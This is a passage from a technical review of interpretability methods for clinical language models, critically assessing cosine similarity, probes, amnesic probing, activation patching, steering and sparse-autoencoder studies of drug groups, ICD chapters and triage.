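For a weight vector w, the difference between the two scores is

w · a − w · b = w · (a − b).

For vectors of length 1, the cosine determines the length of a − b but not its direction relative to w. In the first example, a − b is (0, 0.4), a short vector along the only direction that affects the layer's output. In the second, it is (1, −1), a long vector that has no effect on the output.

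A real layer has many sets of weights, which form a matrix W. After multiplication by W, the dot product of the two terms' embeddings, a and b, is aᵀWᵀWb. This equals the ordinary dot product aᵀb for every a and b only if WᵀW is the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. Trained matrices rarely have this property.

### The mismatch in trained models

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the mismatch in BERT and three other language models of its generation. They split each cosine into the contributions of its 768 entries and found that one to five entries dominated in the later layers. In two layers of XLNet, one of the four models, a single entry accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed one entry from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones.

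They then set individual entries to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. The entries that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Rescaling every entry to the same average and spread brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings. But rescaling gives all entries equal weight, which is still not how the next layer weights them.

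*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a small network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. The easy question needed only a weighted sum, while the hard one needed a more complicated rule. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for about 5%, even though the final step read both in the same way. By a standard similarity measure, the network was very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

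Most of the variation in clinical vectors could likewise reflect the topic, with only a little reflecting assertion status. The small shift that Alshehri and colleagues measured for "not" would be easy to miss in a cosine, but a later layer could give it a large weight.

### Four claims and their evidence

Researchers often say that a model "represents" or "encodes" a concept, and they can mean any of four things by this. The table lists these meanings from the weakest claim to the strongest.

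| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The vectors are close | Their cosine is high compared with random pairs of similar terms |
| A probe can read the information | A simple classifier recovers it for new terms and does much worse on random labels |
| Changing the representation changes the output | Answers change as the concept predicts, while equally large random changes have little effect |
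| The model uses the information in ordinary clinical work | The effect holds on real notes and varied wording, with changes of a size that occurs naturally |

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish between evidence from observation and evidence from intervention. A high cosine and an accurate probe are both observations, so neither shows what would happen if the representation changed. The researchers examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

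Whether a model uses a concept may also depend on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. The restriction seems sensible for a clinical model, which might use the fact that a disease is in the past when summarising a patient's history but ignore it when suggesting a dose.

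### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. The usual kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c))),

where h is a hidden state, p is the probability that a finding is present, and the researcher fits w and c to labelled examples. The classifiers that Prabhu and colleagues trained to read assertion status were probes. A probe can find information that the cosine hides. With w = (0, 10) and c = 0, it separates the two vectors from the first example without difficulty.

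But a probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb just by recognising the word. In the same way, a probe could memorise which words in its training examples are drugs, even if the model has no category for drugs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

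A small neural network probe trained to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the older model ELMo scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear result is therefore better evidence about ELMo, although that probe also memorised a great deal.

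The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the label. A probe for absent findings might detect the word "no" and then fail on "the lungs are clear". Control tasks that give words random labels would not reveal this. Assertion status usually depends on the sentence, and in the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences.

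Belinkov also describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to read it from the models' vectors.

A failed probe also does not show that a model ignores a concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, although probes could read the count from them only poorly. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for these patches, but they no longer influenced the answer.

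### Removing the information

If a model uses some information, deleting it should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from every vector, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For example, removing the second direction from the vectors (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2) would leave both as (0.98, 0).

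They applied the test to BERT's final hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because removing any direction can lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
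|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity, such as person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT depended on the property, though six is a small sample. Comparing each result with the removal of random directions matters because, for example, the method removed 585 of 768 directions to erase detailed parts of speech, which would have damaged BERT whatever those directions contained.

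In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The same information can therefore matter a little in one setting and not in another. An earlier layer may also have used the information, which deleting it at the final layer cannot detect.

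A deletion can leave some of the target information behind or remove other information too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures these problems with two scores, completeness for how fully the intervention changed the target and selectivity (in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's) for how well it left everything else unchanged. Overall reliability is their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 would score only 0.45.

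Even a clean deletion can be hard to interpret. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models to close nested brackets such as "([{}])" in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of about 0.67 on harder versions of the task, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link.

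Further interventions showed that the directions for depth and distance helped to compute the attention link itself, although the models had at first appeared not to use depth at all. The models could evidently manage without information that they normally used. These models had only two layers, and larger ones may have more ways to compensate.

### From a changed output to ordinary use

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions a probe reads are the ones that cause the model's answer in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Their probe uses the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to predict whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of learned directions called features.

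The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

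The model's answer changed from "True" to "False" for 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" for only 4, and its answers did not become more accurate. The features clearly influence whether the model answers "True", but the experiment shows much less about how the model decides whether a statement is true.

An intervention can also put a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. Suppose all natural hidden states lie within a circle of radius 1. An intervention that takes the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved hidden states away from the natural range.

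Moving a model into an unnatural state does no harm if later layers do not respond to the change. For example, if a layer adds the state's two entries, changing the state by (1, −1) leaves the sum the same. But Grant and colleagues constructed examples in which an unnatural state activates a normally dormant pathway and still produces the answer the researcher expected. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

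One precaution is to keep changes to a model's hidden states realistic. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies steering, which adds a chosen vector to those states. The paper compares the chosen vector with random vectors of the same length, and also scales the chosen vector down to the size of the difference between two real prompts. A clinical study could measure the difference in hidden states between reports with and without an effusion, then add a change of that size to the hidden states for new reports.

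According to Joshi and colleagues, successful steering shows only that a direction can control the output, because the model may normally reach the same answer another way. To support a claim about ordinary clinical work, researchers would need to show that removing the information from real notes makes the answer worse and that restoring it repairs the answer. Showing that a probe can read the information from the model's hidden states is a poor substitute for this test. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of clinical triage, models' outputs lagged more than 50 percentage points behind what probes could read from their hidden states.

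### What geometry is good for

Cosines are still useful for exploration. They take little compute, need no labels and, unlike probes, do not require a researcher to choose a property in advance. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier found a link between "mental state" and organ donation in a list of neighbours, and a researcher would probably not have thought to train a probe for it. Belinkov recommends methods without training where possible, because they avoid the risk of memorisation.

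A cosine also gives some indication of how later layers are likely to treat two terms. If a weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the two terms' scores equals their cosine. The chance that both scores have the same sign is 1 − θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees. For the vectors with a cosine of 0.92, the angle is 23 degrees, so the chance of matching signs is 87% and the chance of opposite signs, as in the layer that treated them as opposites, is 13%.

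*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) derives a related result for whole sets of vectors. Several popular similarity measures equal the average agreement between linear readouts over many possible targets. But a clinician usually cares about one target, such as whether a tumour is present, and training may have given the model weights for just that distinction. Lampinen and colleagues also defend the analysis of representations. The easy feature that dominated their network did affect its answers, so the analysis was incomplete but not wrong.

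Noori and colleagues used embeddings to suggest SNOMED CT concepts that might be missing from a patient's notes, and the suggestions often matched concepts that clinicians documented later. Many suggestions were common items, such as urinalysis and low blood pressure, that would often appear in later notes anyway. A fair test would compare the suggestions with a list of the most frequent concepts. It does not matter whether the model uses the relation behind a suggestion, however, because a person can check each one.

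### Systems that use cosine directly

Some search systems use cosine similarity as their last step. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) returns the chest X-rays whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding. No later layer reweights the directions, so if the query "edema and no consolidation" is closest to an X-ray that shows consolidation, the system returns that X-ray.

Other systems rely only partly on cosine similarity. *CLI-RAG* (2025) ranks passages from patient notes by a mixture of cosine similarity and word matching, then gives the highest-ranked passages to a language model that writes a progress note. The cosine helps explain which passages the language model received, but not what it did with them.

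When a system does rely on closeness, errors in the geometry cause errors in its results. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo (2026) searched for evidence that contradicts biomedical claims. Elaborate methods based on embeddings had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, about what a system would score if it always placed the right document 43rd. Sahoo attributes this to negations that were indistinguishable in the embedding space.

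In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) instead built a system that stored an assertion status and a time with every fact from the notes of 43 hospital patients, and chose its search method by question type. On 362 questions, the system scored 8.84 percentage points higher than ordinary embedding search. Because the two systems differed in both stored labels and search method, the comparison does not show how much the labels contributed.

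## What interventions on clinical models reveal about concept use

Researchers have run intervention experiments to study how clinical models handle drug groups, disease categories and the urgency of patients' messages. They mainly use activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders.

### How the methods work

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, A for the first and B for the second. She saves the hidden states from the first prompt, runs the second prompt again and overwrites one hidden state with the saved one. If the model now leans towards A, the copied hidden state carried information that affects its choice. The usual score is

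effect = (D_patched − D₂) / (D₁ − D₂),

where D is the model's score for A minus its score for B, and 1 and 2 stand for the unpatched prompts. With D₁ = 3, D₂ = −1 and a patched value of 2, the effect is 3/4. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the first answer.

Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often get v by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of texts from the average for another.

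A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state from its features as

h ≈ Wz + b,

where z is the list of feature values (most of them zero), each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. The researcher names a feature after the texts that activate it and can then raise or lower its value. The rebuilt state is never exact, so swapping it in changes the model slightly even before anyone touches a feature.

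### Drug groups

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) patched the names of drug groups. They built two-choice questions from the US National Library of Medicine's lists of compounds by pharmacological action. One question is whether ergotamine or araldite belongs to the "vasoconstrictor agents", which narrow blood vessels. The answer is ergotamine, but it becomes araldite if the group is changed to "bronchoconstrictor agents". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 90% of such questions correctly, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model based on Llama, answered 92% correctly.

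In both models, patching the group-name tokens in the first ten of 32 layers changed the answer. The researchers also patched the feed-forward step, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Patching a single layer had little effect, so they patched about ten neighbouring layers together. The average maximum effect was 0.76 for the group-name tokens and 0.80 for the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

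There must be some effect in the early layers, because the two prompts differ only in the group name, and overwriting all of the name's input embeddings turns the second prompt into the first. The fading of the effect after about ten layers is more informative, because it suggests that the model has by then copied the relevant information to other positions.

The strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the name. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on general facts had found the strongest effects at the last token of a name. But "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" both end in "agents", so overwriting that token's input embedding with the other name's changes nothing. If many of the other pairs also end in the same word, the position of the effect partly reflects where the names differ.

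Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish adrenergic alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists and, in a separate test, central nervous system stimulants from depressants. Probes given one token vector at a time performed close to chance, but probes given the sum of a drug name's token vectors were nearly perfect, even on the input embeddings before the first layer. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug group is spread across the tokens of a drug's name and is already present in the input embeddings.

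The design cannot support this conclusion. Each class is one fixed name, repeated in 300 prompts. Llama's input embeddings do not depend on position or context, so the name's embeddings sum to the same vector in all 300 prompts. The probe therefore only has to separate two points, which is possible whenever they differ. Two invented words would presumably give the same perfect score.

The results for single tokens are poor because "central nervous system stimulants" and "central nervous system depressants" share their first three words. Llama processes text from left to right, so the hidden states at those words cannot depend on the fourth. If each word were one token, a probe could do no better than chance on the first three, and its accuracy would be at most 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5%.

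A better test would use many names for each class, so that a probe trained on several kinds of agonist and antagonist could be tested on kinds it had not seen. The patching results do not have this flaw, but they show only that the models use the group name to answer a question that cannot be answered without it.

### Maps of medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, tried to find which layers of five models process ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They used patching, layer removal, a measure of how sensitive the output is to each layer's weights, and two-dimensional maps of the hidden states. Most results suggested that this processing happens in the first half of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, but in the second half of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

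The maps suggest that Llama groups drugs more by medical specialty than by how they work. The evidence is a silhouette score, which compares a drug's average distance a from its own group with its average distance b from the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

At the best layer, Llama's clustering of drugs scored 0.19 by specialty and 0.07 by mechanism, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. A score of 0.19 means that drugs are on average only about a fifth closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. None of the interventions tested whether Llama uses specialty when it answers questions about a drug.

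The patching results for drug doses are hard to interpret. The researchers asked the models whether a patient who took 5 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, would be stable or dead, then changed the dose to 100 mg. An effect should normally lie between 0 and 1, but the average at the best layer was 2.64 for Llama and 7.33 for Qwen-32B (standard deviation 12.29). Values like these can arise when a model gives nearly the same answer to both prompts. For example, if D₁ is 1.2 and D₂ is 1.0, a patched value of 2.0 gives an effect of 5.

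Layer removal has another weakness. GPT-4o graded how badly each removal damaged the answers to medical questions, but the researchers did not compare this with the damage to answers on other subjects. Without that comparison, a layer required for answering questions on any subject would look like one that stores medical knowledge.

### Directions for disease chapters

The broadest test so far is by Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They looked for 17 broad ICD chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, in 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, each labelled with the chapter of its main diagnosis code.

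For each chapter, they averaged the sparse autoencoder features of notes inside it and of notes outside it, subtracted one average from the other, and turned the result back into a direction among the hidden states:

v = W(z̄_inside − z̄_outside).

They call these directions "clinical concept centers".

They first measured how well a single feature separates a chapter's notes from the rest, using AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random note from the chapter activates the feature more than a random note from elsewhere, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the best single features scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes using the whole hidden state scored 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. The notes include the section that states the discharge diagnosis, which may have raised the scores of both the features and the probes.

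The researchers then took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active in other kinds of text. The table gives the range across the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| A bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| The chapter's title | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Full notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
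| Sentences about geography, sports and food | 0.016 at most |

The ten in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the features, so it is not a finding, but the drop for bare diagnoses is still striking. A note has far more tokens than a diagnosis, and so more chances to activate a feature, but notes from the neighbouring chapter are also long and activate almost none. Most of the features probably respond to the symptoms, tests and treatments that surround a diagnosis in a note.

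The hidden states for "acute myocardial infarction" on its own may lack most of what the model represents when it processes a record of a patient who has had one. If so, the cosine similarity between two bare terms could have little to do with how the model treats them in a real record.

### Steering along the chapter directions

To test whether the models use clinical concepts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options. They added the direction for the note's true chapter to the hidden state at the last token, trying several strengths at every layer. They used half the notes to choose the best layer and strength, then measured the effect on the other half.

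| Model | Probability of the correct letter before steering | Change | Change minus the effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
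| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The Qwen results are clear, but the Gemma results are mixed. For both Gemma-3-27B models, the 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero. Random directions did slightly better than the chapter directions in MedGemma-4B and about equally well in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B. In the two pretrained Gemma models, most of the chapter directions' apparent advantage in the last column comes from random directions lowering the correct letter's probability, by 0.035 and 0.032.

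Gemma's small effects may reflect weak steering. In a later experiment, the researchers measured the typical length of the difference between chapters at the layers they steered, which was 18 in Qwen3-8B and 667 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B. The strength that worked best in Qwen3-8B, 30, is about 1.7 times the typical difference, while the highest strength tried in Gemma, 100, is only 0.15 times the typical difference. The Gemma test may therefore have been too weak to reveal concept use, and the Qwen test may have pushed the model beyond its ordinary states.

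The paper used four controls, one of which was steering with random directions. Another repeated the whole search with shuffled chapter labels, to check whether the procedure finds useful directions even when the groups of notes have nothing in common. A third steered each note towards the wrong chapter. These are the right checks, but the paper gives no figures for the shuffled-label or wrong-chapter controls in the lettered task.

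The fourth control tested whether the chapter direction directly raises the score of the correct letter, such as H, without involving any disease. This is unlikely, because the cosine between the chapter directions and the letters' output vectors in Qwen3-8B was only 0.003, and adding the output vectors at the same layer did not reproduce the effect.

In the prompt as printed, the answer options list 11 of the 17 chapters with another chapter's code range. For example, a heart attack has the ICD-9 code 410, which falls in the range given for diseases of the sense organs, not the circulatory system. If the models were given this prompt, a model that relied on the codes would score lower than one that relied on the chapter names.

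The researchers also steered three models while they wrote free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes. The share of diagnoses in the correct chapter rose by 1.1, 1.2 and 2.3 percentage points. Judging from the reported counts, steering Qwen3-8B turned 46 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones. Steering along random directions did not help, and steering toward the wrong chapter made the answers worse.

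This kind of steering requires knowing the correct chapter in advance. The researchers argue that a hospital often knows which department is asking, but a sentence in the prompt can give the model the same information. When they told the models to act as a specialist in the matching field, accuracy on the lettered task rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points in ten models. Naming the wrong specialty changed accuracy little.

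### Separable at every layer, steerable at few

The most important result for reading geometry is that a layer can separate the chapters well and still respond little to steering. In the Qwen models, single features separated the chapters almost equally well from the earliest layers to the last, but steering worked best about 60 to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B, going from the weakest to the strongest dose changed the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at some layers, but by only 0.022 at the layers with the best separation. A researcher who chose a layer by how well it separates the chapters would have missed nearly all of the effect.

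Two details weaken the contrast. The best gain in Qwen3-8B was only 0.069, so much of the 0.283 may be damage from extreme doses. The doses were also the same at every layer, while hidden states tend to grow with depth. Adding a vector of length 30 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100 turns the state by 17 degrees, but adding the same vector to a state of length 1,000 turns it by less than 2 degrees. The layers with the larger change came before those with the best separation, so the same dose was probably stronger in those earlier layers.

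The pattern also differs between model families. In the Gemma models, steering worked best at layers 2 to 11, well before the midpoint. The safer conclusion is therefore that separability does not predict where steering works, rather than that clinical concepts take effect late in a model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two ways of computing the direction. The simpler way subtracts the average hidden states without using the autoencoder. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, steering along this direction raised the correct letter's probability by at most 0.003, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder version. The researchers suggest that the simpler direction also contains components that accompany a chapter in the notes but do not affect the model's answer.

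In a further test, two clinicians compared answers that Qwen3.5-27B had written to orthopaedic questions. Across 194 judgments, excluding ties, they preferred the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activation 55.7% of the time, which could be due to chance. The figure rose to 76% for the quarter of judgments with the largest difference in activation. This is only a correlation, because the test did not intervene on the activation. An answer that stays on topic would activate the direction more strongly and also appeal more to a clinician.

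### Features in health-record models

Some clinical models read coded events, such as test results and prescriptions, instead of sentences. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied one such model, FlatASCEND, which has 14.5 million parameters. At the input, nearly half of the autoencoder's features responded to a single type of event. By layer 6, the average feature responded to about 30 types. One feature responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count.

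Such features look like clinical concepts, but only 21% of them reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, with a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold for a match. Averages over many features may be more stable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a medical version of Qwen3-8B, and its chapter directions had an average cosine of 0.835 with those from the original.

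The features can also lose information. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-IV. The AUROC was 0.914 with the full hidden states, 0.836 with the autoencoder's features, and 0.864 with event counts alone. On records from eICU, another database, the features did almost as well as the hidden states (0.871 against 0.880).

To test whether FlatASCEND uses features linked to warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, the researchers changed those features and measured the effect on the INR values the model generated. They changed the hidden state only by the difference a feature makes, which reduced the noise from inexact reconstruction by a factor of about 86. The effect was larger than with random features in three of four conditions, but it was not statistically significant. FlatASCEND may use these features, but this experiment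 does not establish that it does.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found features in another health-record model that match known syndromes, although the features as a whole form a different system from ICD. Patching one feature measurably changed others in later layers. This is evidence about how the model builds its features, and weaker evidence about its predictions.

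### Triage

*Interpretability without actionability* tested whether interventions can correct a model that misses dangerous cases. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, which physicians had judged hazardous (144) or benign (256). The model flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45%. A probe on its hidden states at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

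The cases come from two sources, and the probe could use this difference to separate hazards from benign cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases are real messages from patients or notes about them. A probe that detected only the source would rank a hazard above a benign case in 132/144 × 188/256 = 67% of pairs. In another 30%, both cases have the same source, and guessing would get half of those right. The probe's AUROC would therefore be about 0.83.

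However, the source cannot explain the whole result. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misordered about 680 of the 36,864 pairs. Even if all of these errors fell among the 11,232 pairs from the same source, the probe would have ordered 94% of those pairs correctly. The evidence is weakest for the real messages, which include only 12 hazards and so provide 2,256 pairs. If all the errors fell among those pairs, the AUROC on real messages would be 0.70. The researchers could settle this by reporting the AUROC on real messages separately.

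The gap of 53 percentage points between probe and model is also misleading, because it is an AUROC minus the share of hazards that the model flagged. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the model 70%. The researchers counted a hazard as flagged only if the response contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care". A better parser raised the share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%. Some of the hazards are privacy concerns, and a good answer to those may contain none of the listed phrases.

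The researchers tried four interventions, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts that users can adjust. For Qwen, the table shows the best reported result of each intervention. For Steerling-8B, it shows the result of switching hazard concepts off, which has a matching random control. Setting those concepts to the high end of the values they take when the model flags a hazard did slightly better. It corrected 19 missed hazards but made the model miss 24 it had previously flagged.

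| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost | Random control: corrected and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 and 29 |
| Setting 20 hazard features in Qwen's layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 and 0 |
| Steering Qwen at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Steering Qwen at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

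The Steerling-8B experiment comes closest to removing a concept and checking whether the model gets worse. Switching off hazard concepts lost fewer correct answers than switching off random ones, so there is no sign that the model relies on them. But the hazard concepts were already barely active. The changes may also have come from chance, because the baseline answers were randomly sampled. Steerling-8B flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards, so resampling its answers would be expected to correct about 36% of the missed hazards and lose about 64% of those it had caught. The random control came close to this, correcting 31% and losing 62%.

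The complete lack of effect at layer 14 is hard to interpret as evidence against concept use. The autoencoder was trained on only 62,662 tokens and averaged 1,455 active features per token, compared with 100 in the autoencoders for the Qwen models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too small to matter, which would explain why intervening on random features had no effect either.

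Steering at layers 22 and 23 worked better. The added vector pointed from the average missed hazard to the average flagged one. At strength 1, the vector corrected as many cases as it lost at each layer, but at higher strengths it helped. At strength 5 and layer 23, it produced a net gain of 10 flagged hazards, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6.

Even the best result left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. It may also be too favourable, because the researchers built the vector from the same hazards they tested it on. They do not report the vector's effect on benign cases. A vector that makes the model recommend a doctor more often would correct missed hazards but also cause more false alarms.

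### Why steering succeeds in one study and fails in another

Vaidyanathan and colleagues present steering as a success and the triage researchers present it as mostly a failure, but their results differ less than those conclusions suggest. In the best triage result, steering raised the number of hazards flagged from 65 to 80 of 144, about 10 more per 100. Steering towards the correct chapter improved written diagnoses by 1 to 2 per 100. The chapter result has better support, with separate notes for choosing the settings and several controls, but the effect is smaller.

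Success in the lettered task meant a higher average probability for the right answer, while success in triage meant a changed decision. A rise in that average from 0.38 to 0.45 counts fully in the lettered task, but a similar rise in triage may change no decisions if the model already preferred the right answer or still prefers a wrong one.

The vectors also carried different information. For the chapters, the researchers chose one of 17 directions for each note according to its true label. In triage, every case received the same vector. That vector had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction from benign to hazardous cases. Steering therefore did not test the distinction the probe had learned, so the small number of corrections cannot show that Qwen ignores that distinction when it answers.

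The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The autoencoder test in triage used layer 14 of 28, which is before the range where steering worked best in the other Qwen models. Steering at layers 22 and 23, which are inside that range, did change some answers. But the models, tasks and autoencoders also differ between the studies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the layer.

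The position of the token may matter too. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three models 60 triage cases and asked for either one of four letters or free text. Probes on the case description identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. At the token where the model chooses its letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. Features that respond to medical text were inactive at that token in every case.

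A vector that represents urgency in the description may therefore have little effect at the final token, where the model represents the case differently. In Gemma 3 4B, Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed or steered the features most closely tied to the answer format, which changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

The Qwen3-8B result also shows why a weak probe should be paired with an intervention. The probe performed close to chance at the final token, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, so information about urgency must have reached the answer. The probe read only layer 31 of 36, through an autoencoder that reconstructs hidden states with an error of about 34%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to patch the final token's hidden states between matched prompts, which would test whether those states carry information about urgency that the probe missed.
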